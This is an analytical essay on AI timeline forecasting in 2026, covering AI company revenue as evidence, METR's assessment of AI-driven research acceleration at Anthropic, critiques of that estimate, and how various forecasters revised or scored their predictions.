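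Later surveys still find a gap between AI's effects on individuals and on companies. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, which McKinsey contrasts with the financial effect on whole organisations. In the previous year's survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, and about half as many now report that it did. In the French survey, 31% of AI-using firms had productivity gains, which is a minority but well above 5%.

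### What the spending is evidence of

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. It is easier to train a model for a test than to persuade thousands of businesses to keep paying for something useless. Todd adds that competition from free models should keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its sales would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so revenue grew somewhat more slowly than use.

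Wiblin thinks sales on this scale refute the old argument that AI is a toy for enthusiasts. That seems right, but few people with long timelines still relied on that argument. Their better arguments are about who is paying and what they are paying for.

One concern about AI revenue figures is circular financing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their platforms. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all renting the cloud company's machines, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales though no outside customer has paid. But this inflates the cloud company's revenue, not the AI company's. The AI company's sales would be circular only if its customers were also spending investors' money, as a start-up that resells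 AI at a loss does. Five of Anthropic's customers pay it over a billion dollars each, so knowing who they are would help show whether its sales are circular.

Some of the revenue is evidence that the models are capable, but not that they are useful at work. Anthropic said that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts think many of these customers were copying Anthropic's models by training their own on the answers.

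The argument that coding accounts for most of the boom is harder to dismiss. You and Bye think the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents crossing a threshold, much as ChatGPT's launch brought OpenAI more than tenfold growth before growth slowed to threefold. They compare this to a stack of S-curves, in which each new ability brings a burst of adoption that later levels off. Whether revenue keeps soaring depends on how many more such abilities are coming, which can't be inferred from past revenue. If the money comes mainly from programmers, it is weak evidence about whether AI could run a café, but it matters more to anyone who expects AI to automate AI research first.

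People in both camps worry about the size of the investment. Wiblin estimates that the industry is spending perhaps $600 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026 and needs roughly that much revenue a year to earn it back. You and Bye put the generative AI industry's revenue at under $200 billion. Revenue would close the gap if it tripled again, but investors would face huge losses if it grew for a year as slowly as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

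The Bank of England has warned that borrowing to pay for AI adds to the risks in the financial system, and that the share prices of AI companies look stretched. This warning would make sense whether AI was improving quickly or slowly, because even very capable AI could ruin the companies' lenders if competition kept its price low. A crash would affect timelines mainly by leaving less money for the next generation of chips.

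### Forecasting coding automation from revenue

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) went further and used revenue to estimate when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

They start from the observation that the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a formula,

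R = R₀ × 10^((C − C₀)/15)

where R₀ and C₀ are today's revenue and index score, and R is the revenue expected at score C. Then they guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and work out when the index will get there. At the recent pace of 15 points a year the formula gives tenfold growth, but they expect a slowdown and assume five- to sevenfold.

The table uses two invented thresholds and starts from $65 billion:

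| Annual revenue growth | Time to $650 billion | Time to $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 12 months | 18 months |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 23 months |
| Twofold | 40 months | 59 months |

While growth is fast, a threefold error in the threshold moves the date by only six to eight months. The growth rate matters far more. If AI revenue growth slowed as it has at other technology companies, the same formula would give a date several years later.

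The revenue method gave a date similar to those from the group's two other methods, which use METR's time horizons and the speedup that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate measurements, because the same people chose the uncertain numbers for all three. The AI Futures Project says its members tried not to look at the results before choosing the numbers, but may still have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. It also says the revenue method ignores profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

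The formula did badly on two recent episodes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the same index score, but Anthropic's revenue began to rise sharply after Opus 4.5. One likely reason is that small gains in reliability can matter a lot to buyers. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job 36% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. A customer might pay a lot for the second agent even if they would pay nothing for the first.

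In the other episode, OpenAI's revenue didn't grow at all over two months in the autumn, in the same weeks that the company published hundreds of new mathematical proofs. At 15 points a year, the formula predicts 47% growth in two months. The formula describes the leading company, so one company falling behind doesn't refute it. But a single company's sales also depend on whether its model is better than its rivals', and very few customers want to buy a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

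*AI 2027* forecast both revenue and AI progress, which allows another test of whether the two move together. In the scenario, the leading company has a revenue run rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion, as Todd points out, and had passed $38 billion by May. OpenAI also exceeded the forecast, even under its own stricter accounting. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that overall AI progress has moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue alone would therefore have suggested, wrongly, that AI progress was months ahead of the scenario.

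## Reports that AI is speeding up AI research

A forecast that extends a trend in index scores, task lengths or revenue assumes that progress will continue at about the same pace. *AI 2027* predicts that the pace will rise once AI does much of the work of AI research, so people with short timelines care more about evidence of this speedup than about any single score. Suppose models need another 45 points on some index to reach AGI. If they gain 15 points a year, that takes three years. If the yearly gain doubles each year, it takes two, with 15 points in the first year and 30 in the second. The METR pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

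The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside the AI companies. Cotra had told Narayanan that outsiders would probably never see it, but in August 2026 Anthropic let METR look at some of it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their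 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
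| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at released models could see Mythos as a single jump, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal scores of unreleased models rule that out.

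METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. One such cause could be reasoning training, which seems to have helped Anthropic's models later than OpenAI's. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

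Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but the people who saw the full case still wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3, and they wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

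In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document; it considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a speedup of 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

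### Twelve times faster, by emoji

The largest reported speedups come from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model had sped up their own work. By October 2026, the reported speedup had reached twelvefold.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge their productivity. Developers in its first coding trial had felt faster while working more slowly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had asked for basic details of Anthropic's survey, such as the question asked and how long people spent answering it.

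Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, came to a similar number by another route. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
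2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speedup has to be the square of the improvement in methods, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might need to be about 10.

A tenfold speedup in this sense is much more than having ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

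She found her figure surprisingly close to the staff polls but stressed that it could be well off. The match is also weaker than it looks because her calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling. It shows how much faster researchers would have to be working if that were true, but doesn't show that they are working faster.

### What OpenAI measured

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the median OpenAI researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By November, the median had risen to $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives a figure of $23,000 for the heaviest users.

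These figures measure how much the researchers use AI, which could rise quickly even if most of the output were worthless. Success rates are more informative. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but 25% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

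If agents completely took over 46% of a researcher's work, and handing it over took no time, the researcher would finish everything in 54% of the time, or about 1.9 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require agents to take over 90% of the work. This comparison is rough, since agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, and Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's. Even so, OpenAI's success rates are hard to reconcile with a speedup close to tenfold.

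OpenAI itself expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its measurements. In September it noted that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, and that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Each researcher was running more experiments, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

Thomas Kwa has tried to infer the speedup at Anthropic from how much more code its staff produce. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He reasons that if coding takes half of research time and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test, then even instant coding can only double the amount of code. A larger rise suggests either that the other work has sped up too or that people are now writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, which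 would be little evidence of faster research.

### From a doubled pace to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to sharply shorten the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's numbers to imply that AI has sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its previous pace.

If the pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI's contribution depends on how the causes combine. If they multiply, as in most models of research, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. If they add, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, which gives 1.8. Starting from METR's measured 1.9 instead of 2 gives 1.67 if they multiply or 1.72 if they add. The uncertainty in the measurement matters far more than the choice between multiplying and adding. With the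 same 80% share and causes that multiply, an overall speedup of 1.3 leaves only 1.2 for AI, and a speedup of 3 leaves 2.4.

The group had not expected an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 so soon. In August, the chance of reaching it by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speedup of this size is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

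Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human ones without AI. They estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
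| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help to research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The estimate from staff reports uses a method that Lifland and colleagues had introduced in August for coding. A speedup of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 before extending the trend. A threefold speedup counts as 2, which doubles to 4, or a fivefold speedup. They accept that the self-reports may be too optimistic, but also think that assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

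Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from AI. They give early dates because the recent pace is already fast. The full model includes that acceleration. It gives later dates if it must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because growth since then is slower than in a typical run that reaches 1.7 by November.

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The methods' agreement is only moderately reassuring because several start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's own account of its research.

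### Was it the AI or the computers?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but had become less comfortable with them by 22 November. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doesn't deny that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but he questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI and whether it is any evidence about superintelligence.

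His main alternative cause is computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but that isn't the same as the compute researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is compute for experiments. Doubling C relative to its trend makes software progress 37% faster, and in Greenblatt's model this makes overall progress 24% faster with no help from AI.

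Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did raise compute (C) above trend. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each extra chip more valuable, so a company would be "crazy" not to buy some. A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), estimates that counting this compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to under half. As a rough illustration, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, the equation gives labour 55% of the credit, and 55% of the 80% that METR assigned to AI is 44%.

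Someone with short timelines could answer that if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI was still the underlying cause. That may be the right explanation of the past acceleration, but forecasters still need to separate the effect of AI from the effect of compute. AI can keep getting better at research without new data centres, but compute for experiments can't stay far above trend for long, because chips are scarce and expensive. If compute caused half of the acceleration, anyone who extends the recent pace through 2027 is assuming that Anthropic will keep finding more compute.

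Anthropic's safety policy depends on the same distinction. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation, rather than extra compute, is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had, but her calculation assumed that compute for experiments stayed on trend. Anthropic could settle much of this argument by publishing how much compute its researchers use.

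### Would Anthropic fire 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as the explanation requires. In his earlier article, he showed that a sevenfold speedup would be enough to multiply the overall pace by about 1.6. He calculated that a speedup that large would also mean Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or give up 91% of its compute for experiments, rather than lose its best models.

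The second figure follows from Greenblatt's equation. Without the speedup, L^0.55 falls by a factor of 7^0.55, or 2.9. Cutting compute to about 9% of its current level has the same effect, because 0.09^0.45 is about 1/2.9. The 98% fits the common assumption that each additional person adds less than the last, so that making everyone seven times faster is worth as much as having 7², or 49, times as many people. Losing the speedup would then be equivalent to keeping one researcher in 49 and firing the other 98%.

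Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. He thinks people pick large multiples too easily, and bets that those who report a twelvefold gain wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, and might have been tempted to call himself five times as productive, although that was one unusual burst of work.

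OpenAI asked its researchers how much compute or headcount they would give up to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a speedup of about 1.3, which Tadepalli calculates would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. He expects the true effect to be only a little larger.

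OpenAI's researchers compared two AI models, while Anthropic's polls asked about the total benefit, so the results aren't quite comparable. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total to about 2. But METR measured the acceleration since October 2025, and GPT-5.2 came out that December. If the two companies are alike, most of the extra help behind the acceleration should have come after GPT-5.2 and shown up in OpenAI's survey, unless GPT-5.2 was itself a very big step. OpenAI's answers are also self-reports, though a question about giving something up may make people think harder than an emoji poll does.

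### DeepMind catches up

If AI assistance were now the main source of progress, the company with the best internal models should keep extending its lead. Tadepalli had expected this to leave only OpenAI and Anthropic in the race, until Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, did very well on benchmarks in the autumn. DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like what METR has described at Anthropic, so DeepMind seems to have caught up without an especially large speedup from AI.

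This is decent evidence against a runaway lead but weaker evidence about the speedup, because a company that is behind can copy methods others have already found and may have more chips. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be weaker than its rivals'. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says more generally that the companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones and reveal an acceleration outsiders can't see, which makes any ranking of released products a poor guide to who is ahead.

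### From AI research to everything else

Even if METR's numbers and its 80% guess are right, they don't show whether AI that surpasses people at AI research would soon surpass them at everything else. Tadepalli argues that the report should not change anyone's mind about that later step, because METR studied AI research. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model treats the step as just another research milestone. Many people with long timelines expect the delay to come at this step, because improving at other work may require data that a company can't produce by running experiments on its own computers. Tadepalli finds this plausible for tasks without clear-cut answers, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

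That seems right, and METR's own conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues do treat the second milestone as less certain than the first, which they all expect in 2027. They would also expect automated researchers to help with the missing skills, as OpenBrain's do in *AI 2027*. For example, an automated researcher might find a way to learn from much less data, but nobody has yet shown that one can.

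Tadepalli also finds people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". Some posted that METR's report had made them feel physically ill. Someone who shortens their timeline when they hear that Anthropic's pace has doubled should lengthen it, at least slightly, when they hear that OpenAI's researchers wouldn't give up very much to keep the newest models. The two changes don't have to be the same size, because a result that forecasters thought very unlikely should usually move them more than one they half expected.

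A surprising measurement can also be wrong. If the AI Futures Project had fully trusted its old model, it would have seen only a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7 times. If METR had, say, a 60% chance of reporting such a speedup when it was real and a 20% chance when the true figure was lower, its report would raise that 4% to only 11%. The February 2027 date comes from model runs that take the 1.7 as given, which makes sense only for someone who trusts METR's estimate much more than these numbers assume, or the old model much less. Lifland and colleagues think the old model was wrong, but they couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why.

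## Who changed their forecasts, and whose forecasts held up

Some forecasters in both camps have moved their timelines toward the other camp's view, which they would not have done if they had taken every result as confirmation of their own. *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, and some well-known sceptics now expect AGI much sooner than they used to.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

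The first reasoning models made forecasters more optimistic about AI's abilities almost immediately. In late 2024 the AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, began asking people to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's announced FrontierMath score beat the median forecast a year early. People who answered after the announcement predicted much higher scores.

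The mood had reversed by autumn. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the predicted arrival of the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the change to disappointment that training on mathematics and code mostly didn't produce models that could also book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this failure had lengthened his timeline because it seemed to rule out one route to very fast progress.

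A forecast can move later simply because time passes without AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2025 to 2034, which puts the median at the end of 2029. If 2025 passes without AGI, the remaining probability covers nine years, and the median moves to mid-2030. The Metaculus forecast moved by 28 months, much more than this effect would explain.

The *AI 2027* authors also found a mistake in their own work. Their first model left out the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find, and including it added one to two years. Their medians have since moved like this:

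| Milestone and date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Strong AGI, November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Automated Coder, about January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| Automated Coder, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| Automated Coder, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – |

The milestone changes from AGI to Automated Coder halfway down the table, so the drop from 2035 to early 2032 in Lifland's column isn't a change of mind. An Automated Coder only has to replace a company's software engineers, while AGI, as the AI Futures Project defines it, has to match top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In August the group also decided that its forecasts would assume companies go as fast as they technically can. Only some members had already been assuming this, so a small part of any later shift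 may come from the new rule.

Lifland's coding forecasts are the easiest to compare over time. When *AI 2027* came out, his median forecast for a "superhuman coder", a slightly higher bar than the Automated Coder, was 2030. He later moved to 2032, and after sixteen months he was back to 2030. His uncertainty around these medians is wide. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that he gave a 10% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance of it arriving by October 2070.

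Kokotajlo shortened his timeline in April partly because he estimated faster progress and partly because he lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder. According to the AI Futures Project, he cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His forecast moved by around a year and a half in total, so perhaps a third of the shift came from his judgement, rather than any measurement, of how much ability is enough.

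The biggest change in forecasts came in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but by November Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

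Short-timeline forecasters sometimes counted fast progress as evidence against their views when it was slower than they had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell nearly two doublings short, and he took the lack of a jump as evidence against the shortest timelines. He was also skeptical of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, though he and the company agreed about the general direction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

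### Three public reversals

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin uses him as the main example of how quickly opinion turned. But Karpathy's public reversal was about what coding agents could already do, and he didn't offer a new date for AGI in the passage Wiblin quotes. Someone could agree with all of it and still expect agents to need years of work outside programming.

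In a January 2026 review, Wiblin argued that most of the gains from reasoning models had come from letting them think for longer, and that AI was on course to become more expensive than the people it might replace. He withdrew most of the argument in July, calling the review perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", after Redwood Research found that agents' costs had stayed near 3% of a person's.

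His list of evidence from 2026 is a good counterexample to the idea that people count everything as support. Five items shortened his timeline and one lengthened it. One, the growth in time horizons, was impressive but exactly what he had expected, so it changed nothing. He couldn't decide about the unit distance proof. The net effect was to move each of his categories by a year:

| Fully automated AI research would be | January 2026 | July 2026 |
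|---|---|---|
| Shocking in | 2027 | 2026 |
| Imaginable in | 2028 | 2027 |
| Plausible in | 2029 or 2030 | 2028 |

He still thought AGI might take until the mid-2030s.

The third reversal was narrower. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people at predicting social and political events, and doubted that they were the right tool for it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he said they were now close. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. He works with a company that builds such agents, so he has an interest in the answer, but the leaderboard is public. Forecasting is also useful for the argument about transfer because it takes judgement about messy events and a forecast can't be checked with a proof. But forecasts are eventually scored, unlike much of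 a manager's work.

### What Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor gave up

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, both long-standing critics of language models, used to think that AI able to do a human worker's job was decades away, if it was coming at all. Helen Toner pointed out that by 2025 both thought it was perhaps ten years away. That shift is larger, in years, than any in the table of *AI 2027* medians, but it attracted much less attention, presumably because "ten years" still sounds sceptical compared with 2027.

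Marcus has changed his view of AI's theoretical shortcomings much less. AI's mathematical results in 2026 impressed him, but he still thinks language models lack generality and need symbolic tools. He can fairly say that his theory led him to expect mathematics to benefit more than other fields, but it didn't help him much in foreseeing how well AI would do there. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the advance in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls.

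Narayanan and Kapoor had less to revise, because they had never predicted that AI abilities would stall. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both camps signed in November 2025, they said that strong AGI developed and deployed within ten years would prove their view wrong. They don't think a company can build it in the lab by scaling up language models, because they believe it needs a slow feedback loop with the real world. Their view may not be proved wrong until 2035, but the two camps said they were working on measures that would show sooner which of their predicted futures is happening.

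### Who was too slow

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the 421 people who took the AI Digest survey. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Todd later scored himself and several other groups, using forecasts that he and others had made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly questions the same experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events.

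| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest median) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest median) | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a set of hacking problems, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest median) | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | 60% (AI Digest median) | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
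| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% a year early |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of LEAP) | 3.1 hours by May |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of LEAP) | 5.7% |

The AI Digest's forecasters did well, and their one overestimate, 88% on SWE-bench Verified, may not have been their fault. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found that about 16% of it was unfair to a model that hadn't seen the answers, so such a model would have had difficulty reaching 88%.

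Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about percentages in the wrong way. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, and near the bottom, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% on a hard test is likely to gain more than two points next time.

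Almost everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, but AI solved one 28 years earlier. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and think-tank researchers in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If that probability is spread evenly over the period, about 4% falls within the thirteen months it actually took. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

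Superforecasters and the public had the worst records of the groups Todd looked at. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 8.6% for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs LEAP. They may have relied too much on assuming that little will change, which serves them well in politics, while AI was continuing on an exponential trend.

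The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares 264 people's answers in summer 2025 and spring 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9. The experts' average rose half as much, and the public's hardly changed. Among all participants, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

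### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. It counts one hit and four misses among the predictions it had settled by September. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code.

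These two verdicts differ mostly because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true four months late as a miss, while Todd considers it nearly right. Five predictions chosen because they attracted attention can't establish how often anyone is right, but Todd still seems a little generous. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged. Well after Amodei's deadline, his own company was therefore still below the 90% he had predicted, and most companies use AI much less.

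*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Its authors graded it themselves, and for the August version they dropped some predictions that had already come due, but they were open about the failures. In the scenario, China's government has gathered its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026, and the leading American company has protected itself against organised criminals and disgruntled staff. They think neither has happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how worried the public would be.

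The AI Digest's forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%. People who follow AI closely seem to have predicted the technology better than they predicted how everyone else would react to it.

Forecasters also did well when they predicted little change. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Supporters of the diffusion view deserve credit for this, but not much more than their rivals, nearly all of whom predicted the same. Their view fits less well with the share of work tasks done with AI, which forecasters underestimated.

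### The joint forecast about new science

In their joint essay, the two camps predicted that in early 2029 AI would probably "not be able to independently discover new science". That forecast already looks wrong for mathematics. OpenAI got most of its October 2026 mathematical results by giving a single agent a single prompt, and experts had failed for decades to solve some of the problems it solved.

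The forecast could be defended in two ways. One is that mathematics needs no laboratory, so it isn't science in the relevant sense. The other is that AI wasn't independent, because people chose the problems. The second defence is better, since choosing what to work on is a large part of research. But a PhD student who solves a famous problem suggested by a supervisor has surely discovered something, and the essay didn't set a higher standard for AI. I think the forecast failed in mathematics and is still open in the experimental sciences.

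The essay also predicted that AI would not be able to work alone for long periods until strong AGI arrived. That prediction has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. The essay expected AI to speed up research "but not dramatically". METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, and it is unclear whether that counts as dramatic. The other predictions have held up better. Benchmarks are saturating on schedule, and people still do most jobs.

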